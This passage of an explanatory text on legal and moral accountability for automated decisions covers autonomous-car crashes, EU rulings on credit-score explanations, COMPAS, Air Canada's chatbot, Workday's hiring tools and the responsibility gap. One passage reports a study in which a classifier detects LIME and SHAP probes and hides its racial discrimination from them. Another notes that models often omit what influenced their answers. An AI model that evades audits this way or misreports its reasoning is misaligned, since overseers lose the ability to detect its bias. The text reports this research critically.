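Complacency probably explains part of Vasquez's behaviour, but it can't explain all of it, because watching television is a choice and people also use phones in cars that don't drive themselves. The board had no recording of her driving an ordinary car for comparison. The 18 operators whom Uber caught breaking the phone ban are better evidence that the job encouraged distraction, particularly because the company seldom checked. They suggest that Uber could have predicted the lapse, which strengthens the case against the company but doesn't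 excuse Vasquez.

### A jury divides the fault

In another case, the manufacturer did face a jury. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

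In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. The jury valued the harm at $129 million. Tesla owes about a third of that, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

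Dividing fault by percentage let the jury blame a distracted driver without excusing the manufacturer. The criminal case in Arizona offered no such option, because prosecutors had not charged Uber. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, even though it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla. Whether this made McGee a moral crumple zone depends on how far Tesla had encouraged him to trust the car. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Uber, by contrast, had trained Vasquez in its system's limitations.

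According to news coverage of the trial, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which an expert they hired later recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and hadn't thought the data existed. It is unclear how much this influenced the verdict, since jurors don't publish their reasoning. The plaintiffs had to struggle to get the kind of records that Uber had given to federal investigators.

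The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

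In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of a misled driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal appeared undecided in early December 2026.

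### Flight recorders for robots

In 2017, the year before Herzberg's death, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the machine sensed and did, along with relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could work out how it had caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka argued that nobody could establish accountability without such a record.

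Uber had chosen to record how its software classified the objects it detected. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data, mostly about the car's movement, and the module for its driver-assistance systems recorded nothing because Uber had switched those systems off. From these modules alone, investigators would have known the car's speed, braking and steering, but not that the software had classified Herzberg as a bicycle.

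Most present rules resemble the factory recorder more than the ethical black box. US federal rules don't require carmakers to fit a crash recorder, but they specify what an installed recorder must store, which has included speed and braking for the five seconds before a crash. In Tempe, a five-second record would have begun after the system first detected Herzberg. A rule issued in December 2024 extends the period to 20 seconds for future cars, but it doesn't add the software's labels or predictions. The European Union requires crash recorders in new cars. A United Nations regulation for cars that keep their own lane also requires a log of when the system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Such a log would help to establish whether the person or the system was driving, which nobody disputed in Tempe. The EU's AI Act more broadly requires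 high-risk systems to log events, but largely leaves cars to separate vehicle law.

California goes further for autonomous cars that companies want to offer to the public. The cars must save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. If investigators also have the exact version of the software, they can remove the bicycle or move the pedestrian in the saved data, rerun the software, and see whether the label changes. Such tests might have revealed what made the software classify Herzberg as a bicycle, which a list of its labels could not show.

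## The right to an explanation: a credit score before the EU Court of Justice

After a fatal crash, federal investigators can go through a company's records, but no one investigates most automated decisions, so the person affected has to ask for an explanation herself. European Union law gives her a right to one in some cases. The leading judgment on what the explanation must contain concerns an Austrian mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month.

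### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The customer, known in court papers as CK, wanted a new or extended contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as too weak. She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by withholding the information, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't provide it.

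That ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the agency comply. The city refused, saying she had already received enough information. She then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), the judgment that eventually followed, lists what the expert considered the minimum:

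- the personal data the agency had used, such as her date of birth, sex and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people received the same value

The expert added that the agency should hand over the scores it had calculated by the same rule for other people in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

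The Vienna court had reason to want such a check. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK information, including a score, suggesting that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her as unable to pay ten euros a month. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what "meaningful information" must contain, and whether it must be detailed enough for the person to check whether it is true. It also asked what should happen when checking it would expose trade secrets or other people's data.

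### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

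A right to an explanation is explicitly mentioned only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself. Legal scholars argued for years about whether the right existed. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, reports that the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, firmly supported "a genuine right to an explanation". The judges agreed with him.

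The Court first had to close a gap that credit agencies could have used to avoid Article 22 altogether. The German agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA outlined its methods but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

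If that argument had succeeded, she would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how the score worked, and the agency that did know had made no decision. This is the supply-chain problem of the rented loan model, reduced to two companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

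The words "draws strongly" are open to dispute because the judgment sets no percentage to define them. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets that test. But if the lender's loan officers approved a third of such applicants after reading their files, SCHUFA could argue that people were making the decisions.

### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union put the Vienna case on hold until it had decided the SCHUFA case. It ruled on the Vienna case on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in the Federal Administrative Court. According to the court's English press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

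Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court differed here from the expert, whose list included the formula. But a company can't avoid giving an explanation by saying that its system is too complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

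The judges did not give CK a general right to check the explanation herself. If Dun & Bradstreet had never shown her the profile it sent to the phone operator, she could demand it as part of her own data, and the company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the favourable score. If an explanation involves trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

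The phrase "actually applied" sets a demanding standard, because the explanation must be faithful and not just plausible. In practice, though, the applicant depends on a regulator or judge to check whether the explanation is true, and the regulator or judge may need an expert, as the Vienna court did.

The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so it didn't decide whether CK should have had her contract. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection regulator sent a circular about it to the trade body for financial service providers (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

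### A secret score at a sentencing

An American court had faced a similar conflict between secrecy and the right to contest a score in a criminal case, *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated Loomis high-risk. The judge mentioned this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

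The program's maker, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

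The court ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and that the score can't be the deciding factor. Reports containing it must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that it uses data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

With those warnings, a judge knows to be cautious, but a defendant still has very little to argue with. If COMPAS had given too much weight to something in Loomis's past, neither he nor the judge could have discovered it. Under the Luxembourg ruling, a judge would at least have seen the secret weights. But the ruling wouldn't have applied to a defendant like Loomis even in Europe, because the GDPR leaves criminal justice to a separate directive.

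As far as the public record shows, none of these three systems was a deep network. According to the judgment, SCHUFA used mathematical and statistical procedures. The ranges and factor values on the Vienna expert's list suggest a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about a person and adds them up. COMPAS was secret too, but in 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well. The obstacle in all three cases was secrecy, the first of Burrell's sources of opacity, since the companies could have explained their scores but chose not to.

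A lender that uses a deep network has a harder problem, since its own experts may not know what principles the network applied. The Court didn't say what happens then, except that complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain. The lender could switch to a simpler model or find an explanation that satisfies a court without interpreting the weights.

### Smallest changes

The Court's own suggestion may offer a solution. In 2017, Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies tell people the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, which they called a counterfactual explanation. A company can find this change by running the model repeatedly with altered inputs, so the method works even on a network that nobody understands.

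The applicant whom the toy loan network refused earned 30,000 and owed 20,000. She scored −0.5 and needed more than zero. For applications close to hers, the score is 3 × income − 5 × debt + 0.5, with both amounts in tens of thousands. Several changes would have got her the loan.

| Change | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Less debt | 30,000 | just under 19,000 |
| More income | just over 31,667 | 20,000 |
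| Some of each | 30,450 | 19,250 |

Which of these is smallest depends on how one measures. The first involves the least money in total, about 1,000, but the third is closest to her application on a graph of income against debt, at a distance of about 875. The most useful one for her may be neither, since she might find it easier to work a few extra shifts than to pay off a loan early.

All three statements are true, but all could leave out the fact she most needs. Suppose the network also deducts 0.6 for her postcode, and its constant is 0.6 higher, so her score is still −0.5. With another postcode she would have scored 0.1 and got the loan. The bank could still write to her, accurately, that she needed debts under 19,000. She would pay off 1,000 without learning that her postcode had kept her from getting the loan.

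A court could prevent this by requiring the bank to report the effect of changing each item separately, including the postcode. The Luxembourg judgment refers to variations in the personal data taken into account, which seems broad enough to support such an order. The order would be easy to follow with two or three inputs, but with several hundred, somebody has to decide which changes to test, and inputs can also matter in combination.

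### Dividing up the score

Feature attribution methods instead divide responsibility for a score among the inputs. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, creates many altered versions of an application and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. If the alterations to an application in the toy network were small, LIME would recover the formula above and show that debt counts for more than income. If they were large, many of the altered applications would have debts below half of income. Unit B is off for those applications, and each extra 10,000 of income or debt moves the score by one point. LIME would then give income and debt smaller weights, with a narrower gap between them.

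SHAP (2017) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It starts from a reference person and substitutes the applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, then averages the effect of each. For a reference person who earns 40,000 and owes 10,000, the network gives a score of 3.5. Lowering the income to the applicant's 30,000 reduces the score by 1, to 2.5, and then raising the debt to her 20,000 reduces it by another 3, to −0.5. In the opposite order, the debt reduces the score by 1 and the income by 3. On average, each lowers the score by 2.

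The result depends on the reference person.

| Reference person | Reference score | Due to income | Due to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 40,000, owes 10,000 | 3.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Earns 30,000, owes 10,000 | 2.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Earns 40,000, owes 20,000 | 2.5 | −3 | 0 |

The bank could therefore tell the applicant that the cause was her income, her debt, or both equally, and support each explanation with correct arithmetic. Real applications of SHAP usually average over many reference people, which makes the result less erratic, but someone still has to choose those people.

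The bank normally produces the explanation. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that methods such as LIME and SHAP are unsuitable when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests, because the giver can choose among many defensible versions. A company could also rig the explanation deliberately. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real records but detected the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create and did not discriminate on those. The explanations largely hid the discrimination.

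### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

These methods work best when the mistake is in the data. If the bank recorded the applicant's debts as 20,000 when she owed 18,000, and the explanation gave the recorded figure and the 19,000 limit, she could see that the figure was wrong and that the error had decided her case.

Counterfactuals and attributions can sometimes expose an unlawful factor, provided someone tests for that factor and the company hasn't rigged the system. They can't show that the network misjudged an applicant, because a counterfactual describes where the network draws the line between approval and refusal, an attribution describes how it reached the score, and neither shows whether she would have repaid. To argue that the line is in the wrong place, she would need to know whether other people with similar finances had repaid. The Vienna expert's list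 of other people's scores would have helped CK check whether the agency had applied its rule consistently, but not whether the people with low scores had really failed to pay.

An explanation may have value even when it exposes no error. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a study of explanation rights in court, distinguishes the practical purpose of letting people contest a decision, which is to correct mistakes, from the respect it shows them. An experiment with 859 British adults suggests that these two purposes can diverge.

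In UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received a general explanation of how the AI worked, others received a specific explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. Confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the specific one. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust.

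The researchers present this as a way for courts to strengthen trust, which it may well be if the rulings are sound. But a weaker wish to appeal is good news only if most of the people who give up would have lost. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 60 percent of both the rightly and the wrongly refused complain. If a courteous explanation cuts both rates to 45 percent, 15 fewer wrong refusals come to light. The general explanation is the more worrying of the two because it reduced the wish to appeal by 0.8 points even though it contained nothing about the particular ruling that a person could dispute.

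The participants were imagining a case, and people with real money or liberty at stake might read an explanation more critically. Even so, a lender would have reason to prefer explanations that soothe people over ones that help them complain. A regulator should therefore judge explanations by whether they help people find mistakes rather than by customer satisfaction.

### Opacity by choice

Companies have other reasons to keep their systems opaque, and some writers think these contribute more to the opacity than the mathematics does. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that no system is wholly inscrutable, because whoever deploys it has decided that it is fit for some purpose. That person can be asked what the system is for, what assumptions it rests on, and how its outputs compare with what happened. In his view, black boxes result largely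 from who has power over whom, and lawmakers shouldn't accept that some systems can't be understood.

This describes Dun & Bradstreet very well, but it fits the X-ray networks that recognised patients' race less well. The researchers who studied those networks had every reason to find out how the networks did it, and failed. Kroll could answer that a hospital would still be choosing to use such a network, and could account for that choice. His argument is therefore a stronger case for holding companies to account for opaque systems than for believing that the systems can be explained.

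The usual defences of secrecy are that disclosure would let people game the system or give away trade secrets. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat both defences with suspicion. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own, like an estate agent who wants a quick sale. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations making important decisions about people are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. These organisations may claim secrecy to protect the quality of their decisions or to hide bias and careless work, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

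They also define gaming more narrowly than companies tend to. If the loan applicant learns about the 19,000 limit and pays off 1,000 of her debts, she has become a better risk, which benefits the bank. She would be gaming the system if she borrowed the 1,000 from her brother and didn't tell the bank.

Cofone and Strandburg would look first at a system's errors to find out when secrecy is hiding something. Suppose 800 of a lender's 1,000 applicants would repay a loan and 200 wouldn't. The lender wrongly refuses 160 of the 800, or 20 percent, and wrongly accepts 10 of the 200, or 5 percent. One would expect this from a company that loses money on bad loans while applicants are harmed by wrong refusals. Under their proposal, a strong imbalance like this, or a large difference between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. The lender could rebut it, for example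 by showing that one default wipes out the profit on several good loans.

Publishing error rates doesn't reveal the scoring formula, so gaming and trade secrecy are weak objections to it. But error rates are harder to measure than they seem, because a lender knows which of its borrowers defaulted but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, it might have to lend to a small random sample of those applicants or check whether they repaid other lenders.

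Disclosure also needn't be the same for everyone. An applicant mostly needs to know about her own case, the public needs to know how often the system errs, and a competitor would want to see the whole formula. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want rules that give different audiences different information, much as the EU judges let a court see information that CK may not see. They argue that companies can disclose a good deal even about technically inscrutable models, such as what data the models were trained on and the main design choices.

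### A fine of €825 million

There had been fairly little enforcement of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions until August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began in 2020, when a human rights association complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

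Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud and, the Dutch regulator found, permanently deactivated some with persistently low customer ratings. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that this went on from 2018 to 2022 without any human review. The 825 million euro fine is the second-largest yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and equals almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

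Anyone can understand a rule that deactivates drivers whose average rating falls below a certain level. The authority objected that Uber let software act without human involvement and didn't adequately inform the drivers. It could establish both without examining how any model worked. The fraud checks may have been more complicated, but the same objection applied to them. If the fine survives, it will be far more than most companies have paid for using systems that nobody can understand.

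The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made such decisions easier to automate by letting a company rely on its own legitimate interests as the legal basis, which the EU's Article 22 doesn't allow. The company must still tell people about the decisions and give them a way to contest them, including review by a human. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) cautions that Uber's process wouldn't necessarily have been legal in Britain either.

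Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system", in the wording quoted by Tech Policy Press, and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it would help an applicant whose bank avoids Article 22 by having a loan officer sign every refusal.

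The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank could explain how it used a score but may not know how the agency calculated it, so applicants will probably still need the SCHUFA ruling to get an explanation from the agency. The Act would also help by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and tell deployers how to interpret the output. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses.

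## Air Canada's chatbot and the question of who answers for a machine

In a Canadian small-claims case about two plane tickets, Air Canada came close to suggesting that its chatbot should be held responsible for its own output. Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA resisted explaining their credit scores, but neither suggested this about its scoring system.

### A refund for a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply also linked to a page on the same site that ruled out discounts after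 travel.

Moffatt bought a ticket there for $794.98 and one back for $845.38, and applied for the refund within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides never agreed, so Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the airline's argument that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, described this as amounting to a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and commentators often attribute those words to Air Canada. The argument would have been strange even if a person had answered Moffatt's question, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell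 customers.

Rivers called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, a chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for everything on it, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. That meant showing that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care over a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, and it cited terms in its contract but never produced them.

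Nobody explained why the chatbot had given that answer. Air Canada didn't disclose what kind of system it was, and since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month, the chatbot may well have been an older, scripted program. Rivers could decide the case without knowing, because the outcome depended on what the airline had told a customer and how carefully it had checked that information. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) considers the decision an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Other courts don't have to follow it.

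The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Rivers's calculation contains two errors. The tickets add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the discounted outbound flight comes to $464.23 with charges and tax, not $474.23, so Moffatt should have received $20 more. Anyone with a calculator can find these mistakes because Rivers published every step, but no one could get that kind of working from the chatbot.

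### A vendor that says the employer decides

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes the case as the first proposed class action to broadly target the automated decisions behind such software.

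Workday told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, calls this the inverse of Air Canada's argument, since Air Canada pointed to the machine and Workday points to the people using it, and regards both arguments as ways of avoiding accountability. But Workday's claim could be true of some customers, such as an employer whose recruiters read every application and often overrule the software. If recruiters never open the applications that the software ranks lowest, it has in practice made the decision.

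In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims against Workday go ahead because federal discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer. At the hearing, she had asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be, and Lin wrote that agency law exists to close "the very gap".

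Lin also refused to treat software differently from a person doing the same job. In an earlier case, a court held an outside administrator liable as the employer's agent for calculating retirement benefits in a way that systematically paid men more. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation. But Lin would not treat a spreadsheet's maker as an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

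On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law too. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, but she held that the company answers directly for its own conduct, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also let one applicant argue that the software inferred illness from signs such as medical leave. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated against anyone.

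The dispute is now over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. To belong, they must show that Workday's tools scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and the company says there is no evidence of this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says that two different companies built the three disputed tools, that the tools learned from different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The applicants reply that the tools apply common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that Lin will hold a hearing in March.

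The applicants don't need to understand how the tools work to win. Their main claims are for disparate impact, which requires showing that a particular practice causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group, but not that anyone intended to discriminate. If a tool recommended 40 percent of applicants under 40 and 25 percent of equally qualified older ones, that would be good evidence even if nobody could interpret any of its weights. But an applicant usually can't see whether a tool scored her at all, so she needs the company's records.

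### Four old excuses

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, which de Laat (2017) summarises in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*. The two disputes contain traces of all four.

One obstacle to accountability is the problem of many hands, which also arises with rented models. Workday's account of two builders and thousands of customers illustrates it. Another is the belief that bugs are inevitable, which makes a faulty program seem like nobody's fault. Air Canada's representative noted the chatbot's error so that the airline could update it, as if that settled the matter. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, which is roughly how Rivers understood the airline's defence. Finally, companies claim ownership without liability, profiting from software but refusing to answer for what it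 does. Air Canada's appeal to contract terms resembles this, although the airline used the software and did not necessarily develop it.

De Laat proposes opacity as a fifth barrier, because people can hardly begin to discuss a decision they know nothing about. This barrier fits Mobley's case better than Moffatt's. Moffatt could compare a screenshot of the chatbot's reply with the airline's policy, whereas Mobley had only rejections and the times they arrived.

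### Whether a chatbot could answer for itself

If Rivers had accepted the argument he attributed to Air Canada and ordered the chatbot to pay, the chatbot would have been accountable in Bovens's sense only if it could understand the tribunal's questions, give its own reasons, and be affected by blame or a penalty.

A current language model could probably answer the tribunal's questions. Given Moffatt's complaint, the chatbot's reply and the airline's policy, it could point out that the reply contradicted the policy and write a relevant response. Philosophers disagree about whether this is real understanding, but a good model can follow a complaint and reply to the point, which is mostly what a tribunal needs from a respondent.

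A chatbot does much worse at giving its own reasons. The experiments with planted hints found that models often leave out what influenced their answers. A chatbot also cannot commit itself to a reason, as a bank can when it defends a refusal to an ombudsman. It can write that the airline refuses refunds after travel because people would abuse them, but it has no authority over fares. Nothing carries over to its next conversation unless its operator stores the exchange.

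A language model can hardly be penalised. It owns no money, so the airline would pay any fine. The airline could retrain or withdraw the model, which might prevent the same mistake, but this is more like repairing a faulty thermostat than punishing a person. A written apology from the model would be very weak evidence that it feels anything, because it learned from a great deal of text by people apologising. Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system has feelings.

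Companies have no feelings either, yet courts routinely hold them to account. They have money to lose, and managers and owners who would mind losing it. A capacity to suffer may therefore matter for deserving punishment, but accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't seem to require it. A machine with its own funds could at least pay compensation, though someone would have to provide the money.

### The responsibility gap

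Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that if the machine can't answer for its decisions, blaming the people behind it instead can also be unfair.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. It is therefore wrong to hold them morally responsible or legally liable for what it does.
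4. Society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

Opacity supports the claim about prediction. Matthias, quoted in *When something goes wrong* (Berber and Srećković, 2023), held that nobody can look at the information inside a neural network or see what is missing from it, and can only infer this from the network's behaviour. Interpretability researchers can now inspect some of that information directly.

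Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to a weapon that chooses its own targets and kills people in a way that would normally be a war crime. Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for such killings, then argues that no one can be. Blaming the programmers would be unfair because they built the weapon to make its own choices. Blaming the commanding officer would also be unfair because the officer's orders didn't determine the target, and it becomes more unfair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. The machine can't be punished because it can't suffer, and if it could suffer, it would deserve the same protection as the soldiers it was meant to replace. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

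The weak point in both arguments is the step from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody is to blame". Someone who releases a tiger in a park can't predict whom it will attack, but knows enough to be blamed. Likewise, Uber couldn't predict the wrong labels its software would produce in Tempe, but knew enough to be blamed for them. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that its targets are unpredictable seems to be in a similar position.

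The argument for a gap is more convincing when people have been careful, for example when a hospital's network fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. But a well-tested drug can also have a rare side effect, so blameless harm did not begin with learning machines, though they may make it more common. Their opacity also makes it easier for a careless company to claim that a failure was unforeseeable, and harder for anyone else to disprove the claim.

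### Replies to the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, including blaming, asking for reasons and demanding change, and thinks these practices can adapt to machines. Moffatt's case gives him some support, because the tribunal reached a sensible result without identifying any blameworthy employee. But the case is better evidence that accountability is possible despite a gap in blame than that no such gap exists.

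Other philosophers think the problem is that too many people are responsible. In their view, the designer, the buyer and the user may all share responsibility, and the hard part is deciding how much each bears, as the Florida jury did for Tesla and the driver.

Santoni de Sio (2021), writing with Giulio Mecacci, separates four gaps that the single phrase hides.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
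|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | A careful hospital's network fails unforeseeably |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to those affected | A loan officer can't say why she followed a score |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | A welfare agency can't justify stopping someone's payments |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm and act on it | Nobody at an airline checks its chatbot against its policies |

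These need different remedies. A better explanation method might help the loan officer, but it wouldn't make anyone check the chatbot. A compensation fund might pay the hospital's patient, but the welfare agency would still owe the public an account. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that any one technical or legal fix will be enough. They want organisations to design both their systems and the human roles around them so that people keep meaningful control.

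The law has long made people pay for some harms without proof that anyone deserves blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful it was. Employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes in the same way. These rules close the part of Matthias's gap that concerns legal liability, because they never depended on whether the manufacturer or employer could predict the particular harm.

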